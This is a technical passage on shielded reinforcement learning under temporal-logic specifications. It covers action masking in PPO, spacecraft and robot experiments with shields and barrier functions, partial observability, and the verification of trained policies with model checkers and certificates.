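One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point but whose brakes have an uncertain effect. The shield keeps enough distance for the train to stop at the braking rate that the current bounds guarantee. At speed v and guaranteed braking rate b, the stopping distance is v²/(2b). At 20 metres per second, raising the guaranteed rate from 0.5 to 0.9 metres per second squared reduces this distance from 400 to about 222 metres, so the train can keep its speed for longer.

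Each bound inferred from noisy measurements has a small probability of being wrong. The system subtracts this probability from a total safety budget, such as one in a million, and skips an update if too little remains. The agent can choose when to use the budget, but its choice must not depend on the measured values. Otherwise, it could keep only the most favourable measurements and make an unsafe bound look justified.

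Feng and colleagues also require that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. This makes the shield more predictable than the safe padding, but does not by itself ensure that the shield eventually stops changing, because bounds on a continuous quantity can keep tightening by smaller and smaller amounts. Requiring every statistical update to use a minimum amount of the budget would solve this. With a budget of 10⁻⁶ and a minimum of 10⁻⁸ per update, there could be at most 100 updates.

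For a finite-state version with automaton-based rewards, the learner could then converge to the best policy under the final bounds. The quality of that policy would depend on how the agent used its budget. If the agent used it on uninformative measurements, the final shield would stay stricter than necessary and could block a route needed for the liveness part.

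## Deep reinforcement learning and continuous control

A table of values is practical for a courier with five reachable states, but not for a spacecraft or a car, whose speeds and positions vary continuously. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate values or choose actions even in states the learner has never visited. A valid shield still keeps the learner safe, because it checks each action regardless of how the learner chose it. But the learner may no longer converge to a policy that maximizes the probability of completing the task.

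### Which steps of the guarantee survive

With a fixed shield, the shielded environment is still an MDP, though an infinite one, and every run still satisfies the safety part. The other steps of the tabular argument can fail.

The reward theorem relied on the number of deterministic stationary policies being finite, which guarantees a positive gap δ between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. With continuous actions there may be no such gap. Suppose the courier chooses a level of haste x between 0 and 1. In each round, it saves one step with probability x and, independently, enters the closet with probability x². At x = 0 the courier serves both rooms forever, but at any constant x above 0 it eventually enters the closet with probability 1.

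Under the two-discount scheme, haste multiplies the return from later rounds by about

(1 + r²·x) · (1 − x²)

in each round. This factor is above 1 for every x between 0 and about r², and it is largest near x = r²/2. So for every r, however small, the policy with the highest return fails the task with probability 1. The practical harm can be tiny: with r = 0.01, the best x is about 0.00005, and the courier enters the closet once in 400 million rounds on average. But no choice of r makes the policy with the highest return the best policy for the task.

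Q-learning's convergence theorem also doesn't apply, because a network can't update one estimate without changing others. Suppose a network with a single weight w estimates the value of one state as w and the value of the next state as 2w. There are no rewards, so the correct weight is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the first state is 1.98w, so repeatedly updating only that state pushes any nonzero w further from 0. A discount factor below 0.5 would prevent this here, but the liveness rewards need discount factors close to 1.

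The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers continuous spaces, but it assumes that the learning algorithm converges on ordinary problems, which deep reinforcement learning algorithms are generally not guaranteed to do.

### Masking blocked actions

Policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjust action probabilities directly. The network gives each action a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. After collecting some experience, the learner changes the network's weights in the direction

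Σ A(s, u) · ∇ log π(u | s),

where the sum runs over the state-action pairs it tried, π(u | s) is the probability of action u in state s, and the advantage A(s, u) is the action's return minus the expected return from that state. Actions that did better than expected become more likely.

In such a method, a pre-shield acts as an action mask, which sets the probabilities of blocked actions to 0 and rescales the others to sum to 1. If the learner also uses these masked probabilities to compute the gradient, it gets the correct gradient for the shielded MDP.

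The learner can go wrong if it uses the mask to choose actions but leaves it out of the gradient. Suppose that in room b the network gives "back" a probability of 0.1, a new action "stairs" 0.3 and the blocked "balcony" 0.6. The mask raises the first two to 0.25 and 0.75. "Back" has a return of 0.99 and "stairs" 0.90. If the learner uses these raw returns in place of advantages, the scores change on average in these proportions:

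| Probabilities in the gradient | Back | Stairs | Balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | +0.017 | −0.017 | 0 |
| Unmasked | +0.155 | +0.398 | −0.554 |

The unmasked gradient raises the score of "stairs" faster than the score of "back", although "back" is better. Subtracting the exact expected return, 0.9225, removes this error on average. In practice the learner has to estimate this return, and early estimates can be poor.

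PPO needs particular care because it compares an action's current probability with its probability when the learner collected the data. If the learner records a masked probability of 0.25 for "back" and later computes an unmasked one of 0.1, the ratio is 0.4 even though the network has not changed. Under a common setting, PPO does not learn from an action's bad results once this ratio falls below 0.8, so it would learn nothing from the bad results of "back". The learner should therefore store the mask with each step and reuse it in the update.

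TempestPy, the 2026 toolkit described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, supplies such masks through Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement-learning environments. The designer provides a model, a safety property, a risk threshold and a function that maps each observation to a model state. In the toolkit's example, the shield blocks an action if the lowest achievable risk of a violation within 15 steps exceeds 0.05. If every action exceeds the threshold, the mask allows the least risky ones, so the learner can always act, but the shield no longer enforces the threshold.

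The toolkit also extends MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, with random transitions and additional agents that may behave adversarially. It generates the shield's model automatically from each environment's definition, which removes the most laborious step for these grids. A designer with a physical robot still has to write the model and the translation function.

### Replacing and projecting actions

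With a post-shield, the learner follows the correct gradient if it records the action it proposed together with the reward it received, because the shield is then part of the environment. If the learner instead records the executed action as if the network had chosen it, the data no longer match the network's probabilities.

In the example above, suppose a post-shield replaces "balcony" with "stairs". The courier then executes "stairs" 90% of the time, and its expected return is 0.909. If it records proposals, the average score changes are +0.0081 for "back", −0.0027 for "stairs" and −0.0054 for "balcony". If it records executed actions, they are +0.0081, −0.0081 and 0. A courier that records executed actions therefore gets no signal to stop proposing "balcony", although the shield turns each such proposal into "stairs", the worse action.

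For continuous actions, a shield usually projects an unsafe proposal onto a nearby safe action. Suppose speeds up to 1 are safe and the best speed is 0.5. Proposals of 2 and 3 both result in a speed of 1 and earn the same return, so the rewards give a network that proposes speeds around 3 no signal to slow down. Recording the executed speeds instead of the proposed ones doesn't solve the problem, because the learner has no data about proposals above 1 and must extrapolate.

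A penalty proportional to the correction restores the missing signal. At 50 points per unit, lowering the proposal from 3 to 2 reduces the penalty from 100 to 50. But the penalty also changes what the agent maximises, and it leaves the best policy unchanged only if that policy needs no corrections.

### A spacecraft trained with and without its shield

In *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024) trained a simulated satellite to photograph targets on Earth. Every three minutes, the policy chooses one of four modes: charging the batteries, slowing the reaction wheels that turn the satellite, or taking images in mode A or mode B. The safety part of the task forbids a charge below 20% and wheel speeds above 80% of the maximum. The liveness part requires five sharp images in alternating modes, starting with mode A. This part is a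 co-safe formula, which means that finitely many steps of a satisfying run are enough to show that it satisfies the formula.

The reward comes from an automaton for the formula. The agent earns a reward for completing the task and a smaller one each time the automaton changes state along the way. If the automaton enters a state from which the agent can't complete the task, the agent loses 1 point and the episode ends. After a success, the automaton restarts so that the agent can earn more.

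Reed and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding intermediate progress weakens the link between return and the probability of success. The restarts weaken it too, since a policy that completes the task three times in half the episodes and never in the others can outscore one that always completes it once. But rewards for completion alone were too rare. With the same amount of unshielded training on the combined specification, 38.9% of runs ended in spacecraft failure under the original reward and 1.4% under the modified one.

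To build the shield, they divided the satellite's charge, wheel speed and rotation rate into 100 regions. They estimated the transition probabilities by running a physics simulator 10,000 times for each region and mode. The classical safety game never found a safe action in this model, so they built three shields that tolerate a risk of 0.05:

- The one-step shield allows an action if the probability of a violation at the next step is below 0.05.
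- The two-step shield also treats regions with no allowed action as unsafe, and repeats this until nothing changes.
- The Q-optimal shield allows an action if the probability of a later violation is below 0.05 when the safest possible actions follow.

Because risk accumulates at each step, the two-step shield guarantees safety over a 90-step episode with a probability of only 0.95⁹⁰, or about 0.01. The measured results were far better, which Reed and colleagues attribute to an overly conservative model. The next table gives the range across the three shields, each tested in 1,000 runs.

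| Training | Shield in tests | Task completed | Safety violated | Corrections per successful run of 90 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, reward for task only | no | 92.7% | 55.3% | none |
| No shield, reward for task and safety | no | 90.9% | 11.7% | none |
| No shield, reward for task only | yes | 79.2–82.0% | 0.2–0.6% | 13–14 |
| No shield, reward for task and safety | yes | 85.2–86.2% | 0.4–0.9% | about 4 |
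| Shield, reward for task only | yes | 61.6–64.8% | 0.5–1.0% | 41–44 |
| Shield, reward for task and safety | yes | 72.6–74.9% | 0.2–1.2% | 47–49 |

Policies trained with the shield completed the task less often than policies trained without it, even when both ran under the same shields. The shields therefore allowed a higher success rate, and the shielded learners had not found the policy most likely to complete the task. Their reward may explain part of the gap, because it was not exactly the probability of success.

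Reed and colleagues' explanation is that the policy learned to rely on the shield. The shield replaced 54% to 60% of the policy's actions, averaged over successful and failed runs. Corrections carried no penalty, so the policy had little reason to learn when to charge the batteries or slow the wheels. The network was also small, with two hidden layers of 10 units each, and was trained for only 460,000 steps. The experiment does not show how much each of these factors contributed.

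For a satellite with a good simulator, these results favour training with safety in the reward but no shield, then adding the shield for deployment. Training without a shield would not be acceptable for a robot that learns on real hardware.

### Barrier functions

A robot that chooses its speed and steering angle has no finite list of actions to mask. A control barrier function instead limits how quickly the robot can approach danger. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The shield requires

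dh/dt ≥ −α · h

for some positive constant α. Then h can shrink at most exponentially, so it never becomes negative. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. At each step, a small optimisation problem finds a control that satisfies this condition.

*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) describes an early system that combined this kind of shield with automaton-based rewards. A simulated robot had to visit one of two regions and then a third, staying inside a channel until it got there. Two moving obstacles crossed the area. The robot was trained with PPO, using a reward that measured how close it was to the automaton's next useful transition.

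The automaton also supplied barrier constraints, which the shield used to keep the robot away from any event that would lead to a trap state. A separate control Lyapunov function pulled the robot towards the nearest region that would advance the automaton. This sped up early learning but made it less stable, because the function did not account for the channel and the obstacles.

The barrier function prevented every violation of the channel constraints during training. It did not cover the moving obstacles, whose motion was unknown, so the robot had to use the reward to learn to avoid them. In 20 test trials with the barrier always on, agents trained with it succeeded more often than agents trained without it. The latter had learned to leave the channel to get around obstacles, and they got stuck at its edge when the barrier stopped them.

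This only appears to contradict the spacecraft results, since both experiments involve a mismatch between training and deployment. Li and Belta's agents, trained without a shield, learned routes that the barrier later blocked. When a shield was added to the satellite, its success rate fell by 11 to 14 percentage points if it had been trained only on the task, but by only about 5 points if the reward had included safety. Training with a shield avoids the mismatch, but the policy may come to depend on the shield's corrections.

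*Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai and Vasile, 2021) extended the approach to tasks that repeat forever. One cart-pole task requires the cart to visit two regions infinitely often without dropping the pole or leaving the track. Other tasks send a simulated car around five regions, or a Mars rover around ten sites at the edge of a crater.

The shield uses exponential barrier functions, which also constrain higher derivatives of h. This is necessary when the robot controls its acceleration and can't change its speed instantly. The physical parameters in the model are wrong by 25% to 40%, so the learner estimates the unknown part of the motion with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives an error range for each estimate. The shield keeps the robot safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, where δ is the chosen error probability and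 n is the number of state dimensions. For δ = 0.01 and n = 4, this is about 0.96. If no available control satisfies the barrier condition, the optimisation relaxes it with a large penalty, and the guarantee no longer covers the original safe set.

The rewards come from a generalised Büchi automaton with an accepting frontier and two discount factors. The experiments used discount factors of 0.9 at accepting states and 0.99 elsewhere, which corresponds to r = 0.1. This is large enough that a policy that always succeeds but needs 100 ordinary steps between accepting visits has a return of about 0.15, well below the 0.50 of Hahn and colleagues' gamble. Additional rewards for reaching new automaton states make learning easier but don't reduce r.

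The learner is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions, with a separate pair of networks for each automaton state. Cai and Vasile point out that when the shield corrects an action, the robot executes the corrected version but the learner attributes the reward to the original proposal. The network then gets no useful feedback about unsafe proposals and may keep steering the robot along the edge of the safe set. They therefore add "exploration guiding". When the shield corrects a proposal, the robot still executes the safe action, but the learner stores the original proposal with a penalty proportional to the correction and records the automaton as having entered an unsafe state.

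### Does guiding preserve the optimal policy?

Cai and Vasile claim that this procedure preserves the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the specification. Their argument assumes that every optimal policy is safe, because safety is part of the specification. This holds if the best policy succeeds with probability 1, but they require only that some policy succeeds with probability above 0. In Bozkurt and colleagues' 5×6 grid, the best policy for the whole specification sometimes violates safety, so a surely safe shield has to change it.

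They also treat every correction as evidence that the proposed action violated the safety part, but a barrier function can be stricter than the safety part. For example, a robot 10 metres from a wall might approach at 6 metres per second and still brake in time, but a barrier with α = 0.5 would limit it to 5. Penalising this correction discourages a safe policy. The penalty preserves the optimum only if at least one optimal policy also satisfies the barrier condition at every step.

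Finally, Cai and Vasile's proof assumes that the learner optimises every state-action value exactly. They acknowledge that this is impractical in continuous spaces and that a policy may be suboptimal when training stops. The theorem therefore applies to an ideal learner rather than to the networks in their experiments.

The experiments support guiding as a practical technique. On the cart-pole task, agents with guiding stayed safe during training and reached the same performance as unshielded agents. Without guiding, the shield interfered with learning and the policy kept the cart close to its limits. On an inverted pendulum, the corrections shrank sharply during training, which suggests that the network had learned to propose safe actions. The safety components added substantial computation on the largest task, where training the rover took 40.4 hours with them and 22.7 hours without them.

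### Partial observability and removing the shield

A shield blocks actions based on the agent's state, which a robot's sensors may not identify. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) track the set of states consistent with all observations and actions so far. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in that set. Suppose a courier could be either in a room or on a landing, and turning right is dangerous only on the landing. The shield blocks the right turn until an observation rules out the landing.

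Carr and colleagues require the agent to avoid bad states on every possible run and to reach a goal with probability 1. Their shield also blocks dead ends, much like the stronger shield for the courier. They prove that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every allowed action in any situation it keeps returning to. The theorem requires a model of exactly which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities. It gives no bound on how long the agent will take.

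They tested five deep-learning algorithms in six grid environments where the agent earned little or no reward before reaching a goal. In one grid with obstacles, an unshielded random policy crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded random policy reached the goal after about 47. The shield thus made the reward much easier to find. It helped less in a pursuit task, where a random policy reached the goal about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it.

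Learning speed also depended on what the agent observed. In the obstacle grid, a shielded agent that saw only the current observation needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn how to interpret it. An agent that also received the set of possible states learned much faster. This matches the tabular case, in which the learner has to observe whatever memory the shield uses.

Carr and colleagues also tested whether agents could do without the shield after learning with it. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. In two settings, they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either at once or gradually, by applying it with a falling probability. The violation counts are averages over the six environments, with at most one violation per episode.

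| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch-off, violations occurred in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. Masking may explain this, because a masked action gets no direct update in the state where the shield blocks it. A network can learn to prefer "back" to "stairs" and still give "balcony" a high probability, so the agent starts choosing "balcony" once the mask disappears. During a gradual switch-off, the agent occasionally takes a previously blocked action, receives a negative reward and learns to avoid it while the shield still prevents most accidents.

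Even the gradual method caused some violations, so it suits cases where the shield is stricter than necessary or an accident is tolerable. If the safety part of the specification must hold, the shield has to stay on after training.

### Enforcing the safety part or learning it

A learner can also learn safety from penalties, as the satellite did when it trained without a shield. On a simpler task with one target, adding safety to the reward reduced the violation rate from 27.1% to 3.5% and barely changed the success rate. On the harder task, 11.7% of runs still violated the safety part. The penalty was only 1 point, while the average return in training was about 2.5, so an occasional violation could still be worthwhile.

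The systems offer different guarantees, and each depends on its own assumptions.

| System | Safety during training | Task performance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues, safety in the reward | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Reed and colleagues, two-step shield | at least 95% per step in the estimated model, from a safe region | no guarantee |
| Li and Belta | channel constraints hold if the robot's dynamics are known | no guarantee |
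| Cai and Vasile | probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ while the barrier condition can be met | claimed optimum for an exact learner |
| Carr and colleagues | surely safe if the possible transitions are correct | reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying all allowed actions |

Carr and colleagues' guarantee that the agent completes the task holds even for a random policy, so training the network only helps the agent reach the goal sooner. In the other systems, whether the agent completes the task also depends on how well the network learns, so a designer has to test or verify the particular policy that training produced.

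## Checking that the trained policy satisfies the specification

Convergence theorems describe the policy that training approaches in the limit, but a robot runs the policy it had when training stopped. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, point out that even if a reward scheme guarantees that the optimal policy maximises the probability of satisfying the specification, it can still guarantee nothing about a trained policy that may not be optimal. A designer who has a finite model of the environment can compute the trained policy's probability of success exactly, but only weaker claims are possible without a model.

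### The exact check

Fixing the policy removes all choices from the product MDP and makes it a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probability of each possible next state. The check has four steps.

1. List every product state the policy can reach, including the shield's state, and compute the probability of each transition. If the policy randomises, multiply its action probabilities by those of the environment.
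2. Find the bottom components, which are sets of states that the chain can never leave and in which each state can reach every other. With probability 1, a run enters one of them and then visits all its states infinitely often.
3. Mark a bottom component as good if it contains an accepting state and no safety violation.
4. Let h(s) be the probability of reaching a good component from state s. Set h to 1 in good components and 0 in the others, and solve h(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · h(s′) for the remaining states.

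Suppose the trained courier prefers "back" in room b but still explores 5% of the time, choosing evenly between "back" and "door". It then moves from (b, 1) to (a, 2) with probability 0.975 and to (c, 2) with probability 0.025. The only bottom component is the closet state (c, 0), which is not accepting, so the courier satisfies its task with probability 0. With exploration off, the transition to (c, 2) disappears, so (b, 1) and (a, 2) form a good bottom component and the same policy succeeds with probability 1.

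The equations matter when a run can end in more than one component. Suppose the courier starts in a lobby. At each step, it stays there with probability 0.5, moves to room a with probability 0.3 and moves to the closet with probability 0.2. With exploration off, the equation for the lobby is h = 0.5h + 0.3 · 1 + 0.2 · 0, so h = 0.6.

A policy succeeds with probability 1 exactly when every bottom component it can reach is good. This depends only on which transitions are possible, so errors in the probabilities do not affect it. Success probabilities between 0 and 1 can be very sensitive to such errors. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) analyses a children's board game that players win with probability 0.63 under optimal play. When the probability of each die face may lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, the best chance of winning ranges from 0.43 to 0.80.

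The check can also fail a neural network that almost never makes a mistake. A policy network trained with PPO usually gives every unmasked action a positive probability, so the courier's success probability is 0 even if the network opens the door only once in a billion visits. The designer can instead deploy a policy that always takes the most probable action in each state, and check that policy. Reporting the expected time to failure also helps, since it is 40 laps for the exploring courier and a billion for the network.

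### Tools for the check

PRISM and Storm are general probabilistic model checkers, which compute these probabilities from a model and a formula. Mungojerrie combines a model checker with the learning algorithm.

| Tool | Model | Specification | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | PRISM language, or an explicit list of transitions and labels | LTL formula | The designer exports the policy's Markov chain and loads it |
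| Storm | PRISM or JANI language, an explicit list, or Python code | LTL formula | A Python call applies the policy to the MDP |
| *Mungojerrie* | PRISM language, for MDPs and two-player games | LTL formula or automaton | The tool builds and checks the chain after learning |

For the courier's exported chain, the PRISM query is

P=? [ (G !"x") & (G F "p") & (G F "q") ].

Replacing P=? with Pmax=? and checking the MDP itself gives the highest probability over all policies. PRISM translates the formula into an automaton and builds the product. According to PRISM's *Automata generation* page, an external translator must supply a deterministic automaton, so the designer cannot simply reuse the LDBA that computed the rewards. Building a second automaton from the whole formula is useful because it can expose a mistake in the first one or in the split between safety and liveness.

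If the policy uses LDBA jumps, the exported chain should merge each jump with the environment action that follows it. Otherwise the chain repeats a label at the jump, which can change whether a formula with X or a deadline holds. Checking the formula can also give a higher probability than checking LDBA acceptance, since a run may satisfy the specification even though the agent jumped at the wrong time.

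Storm has supported LTL since version 1.6.4, using Spot or another translator, according to its *Releases* page. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020), which lists LTL as a missing feature, is out of date on this point. Exchanging models has also become easier, because Storm 1.13.0 added support for a binary format called UMB (Storm, 2026), which PRISM's *Explicit Model Import* page also lists.

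Numerical settings can affect the answer. When Volk and colleagues loosened Storm's precision setting from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, the computed chance of winning fell from 0.63 to 0.58. Storm can use exact fractions instead, which avoids this error but takes longer.

*Mungojerrie* includes a small example that can be checked by hand. A gambler starts with 5 units, places fair bets, and wants to reach 7 units without dropping to 1 unit more than once. The learned policy avoids 1 unit and always ends at 0 or 7. Fair bets keep the expected wealth at 5, so the probability of success is 5/7, which is also the highest any policy can achieve.

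If the policy is a neural network, a program can query it in every reachable state of the model and build the chain from its outputs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* names COOL-MC and MoGym as tools for verifying learned policies.

### Certificates for large state spaces

If the model has too many states to list, a certificate can replace the search for bottom components. For a Büchi condition, the certificate is a nonnegative function W whose expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step from a non-accepting state. W may rise after the run visits an accepting state. Since W cannot fall forever, the run must return to an accepting state with probability 1.

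Abate and colleagues show that a value function can supply W. Give one point per accepting visit, use a constant discount factor γ, and let V be the policy's value. If the policy satisfies the condition with probability 1 and the expected time to the next accepting visit is bounded, then

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

is a valid certificate. For the courier with exploration off and γ = 0.9, W is about 5.74 at (a, 0), 5.26 at (b, 1) and 4.74 at the accepting state (a, 2), so it falls by at least 0.47 at each non-accepting step. In the closet, W stays at 10 and the certificate fails.

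One point per visit is a poor reward for choosing between policies, but it works here because the certificate concerns a single policy. Abate and colleagues tested their certificates on a finite grid world and confirmed the satisfaction probabilities with PRISM. Proving that the decrease holds in every state is the difficult part in continuous environments, because a network's estimate of V contains errors.

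### Why finite test runs are not enough

The exploring courier passes a 20-lap test with probability 0.975²⁰, about 0.60, although it fails its infinite task with probability 1. Detecting the problem with 95% probability takes 119 laps, or about 30,000 if the courier opens the door an average of once in 10,000 laps. Rarer failures require longer tests, so no fixed test length is enough for every possible failure rate.

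A finite run cannot refute the liveness part either, unless the designer knows that the agent has no way back, as in the closet example. One bad run proves that the policy can violate the safety part, but even many good runs don't rule out a rare violation.

The same limit applies to model checkers when they sample runs instead of solving equations. According to PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* page, this mode does not support LTL-style path properties. Even for an "eventually" property, some paths may have no finite prefix that determines whether the property holds, so PRISM stops each path after 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if the property is still undecided.

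### Finding the cause of a failure

When a trained policy fails, four tests in the following order help to separate the possible causes. The first two require no retraining.

If the trained policy fails to satisfy the specification, comparing the best achievable success probability with and without the shield helps locate the cause. Both values should be computed for the whole specification, using the most accurate model available. If both are low, the task is nearly impossible in this environment and more training will not help. If only the shielded value is low, the shield blocks every good route, either because its abstraction is too coarse or because every good route carries some risk. If both are high, the fault lies in the policy or its training.

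If success rises to the shielded maximum when the policy is evaluated with exploration off, exploration caused the failure and the learned policy is sound. A shield that also blocks entry to dead ends would protect the courier while it continues to explore. If success falls instead, that suggests a tie between action values. A policy that always picks "wait" over an equally valued "back" makes progress only through its random actions, so it stalls without them.

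If lowering r and retraining improves success, r was probably too large, so that a worse policy had the highest return. If nothing changes, the learner may need more training, especially since a smaller r slows learning. With a model, the designer can tell these cases apart before retraining by computing the policy with the highest return and checking its success probability. In the earlier example with the lift and the detour, the lift has the highest return at r = 0.01, so r is too large. At r = 0.001 the detour has the highest return, so a courier that still takes the lift has a training problem, such as too few episodes or a wrong maximum in the update.

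It helps to log the shield's interventions and the automaton state in which the agent stalls. With a post-shield, the log can include the number of proposed actions the shield replaces. If the system uses a pre-shield, the log can record how much probability the network assigns to blocked actions before masking.

| Where the agent stalls | Shield interventions | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state with no way to continue the task | few | The shield allows a dead end |
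| State with an allowed way forward | many | The learner keeps proposing a blocked action, perhaps because it updates the wrong action |
| State with an allowed way forward | few | A tie between waiting and moving on, or too little exploration |
| LDBA state before the jump | any | The action mask removes jumps, or the agent has not learned to jump |
| LDBA trap state | any | The agent jumped too early |

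The automaton itself can cause the last problem, so replacing it can help when changing r does not. *Mungojerrie* compares two automata for "eventually always x, or infinitely often y" on a model with 108 decision states in two long chains. One chain shows x for a long time and then only y, while the other does the reverse. With one automaton, a long stretch of x can lead the agent to commit to "always x" too soon. After 2,000 episodes, most policies trained with this automaton succeeded with probability 0.5, while training with the other reliably produced policies that succeeded with probability 1.

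If a safety violation occurs while a shield meant to guarantee safety on every run is active, the model lacks a transition, a label is wrong, or the program applies the shield incorrectly. The designer should fix this fault before examining the rewards.

### What can be claimed without a model

A surely safe shield still supports the safety claim, as long as the designer also reports the assumptions about the shield's model and labels. The liveness claim needs evidence beyond the shield and these assumptions.

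Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, study the simpler question of whether a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1. They prove that no algorithm can learn or check a certificate for this with a number of samples that depends only on the size of the MDP and the desired confidence. As with the courier with two buttons, the obstacle is that a decisive transition can be too rare to observe. If the policy can reach the target only through a transition with probability 0.0001, an algorithm needs about 30,000 samples for 95% confidence.

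A known lower bound on the positive transition probabilities helps with checking, as it does with learning. Akshay and colleagues use such a bound to learn a sufficiently accurate model and compute a certificate from it. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) uses one to check full LTL on Markov chains by detecting when a sampled run has very probably entered a bottom component. Suppose every transition of the courier's chain has probability at least 0.1. If the courier has left each of (b, 1) and (a, 2) 50 times without reaching a third state, the chance that these samples missed a possible transition to a third state is at most about 2 · 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.01.

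The bound must hold for the Markov chain induced by the policy, not only for the environment. On each visit to b, the exploring courier opens the door with probability 0.025, so there is a 28% chance that it never opens the door in 50 visits.

If no such bound is available, the designer can still estimate success over a fixed number of steps. Suppose none of 300 independent 100-lap runs fails. Since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such runs succeed. If every lap has the same independent risk of failure, the 30,000 successful laps let the designer claim, with the same confidence, that this risk is at most about 0.0001. The courier would then complete 1,000 laps with probability at least 0.90, but the per-lap limit gives no positive lower bound on the probability of success over an infinite run.

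The choice of confidence interval matters when failures are rare. One formula in PRISM's manual gives an interval whose width is proportional to the square root of the estimated variance. Applied by hand to 300 successes and no failures, it gives a width of 0, as if the estimate were certain. A second method in the manual avoids this by using a bound that holds for any variance, but it needs about 18,400 runs to estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) reviews which tools and methods give valid guarantees.

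A useful report for the courier might read, "With the shield on and exploration off, 0 of 300 runs of 100 laps failed; with 95% confidence, at least 99% of such runs succeed." It should also give the starting states, the value of r, the number of shield interventions and the results for every training run, including failed ones. If the designer used test runs to choose among several policies, the reported figures should come from new runs, because the chosen policy may have done well by luck, like the exploring couriers that passed the 20-lap test.
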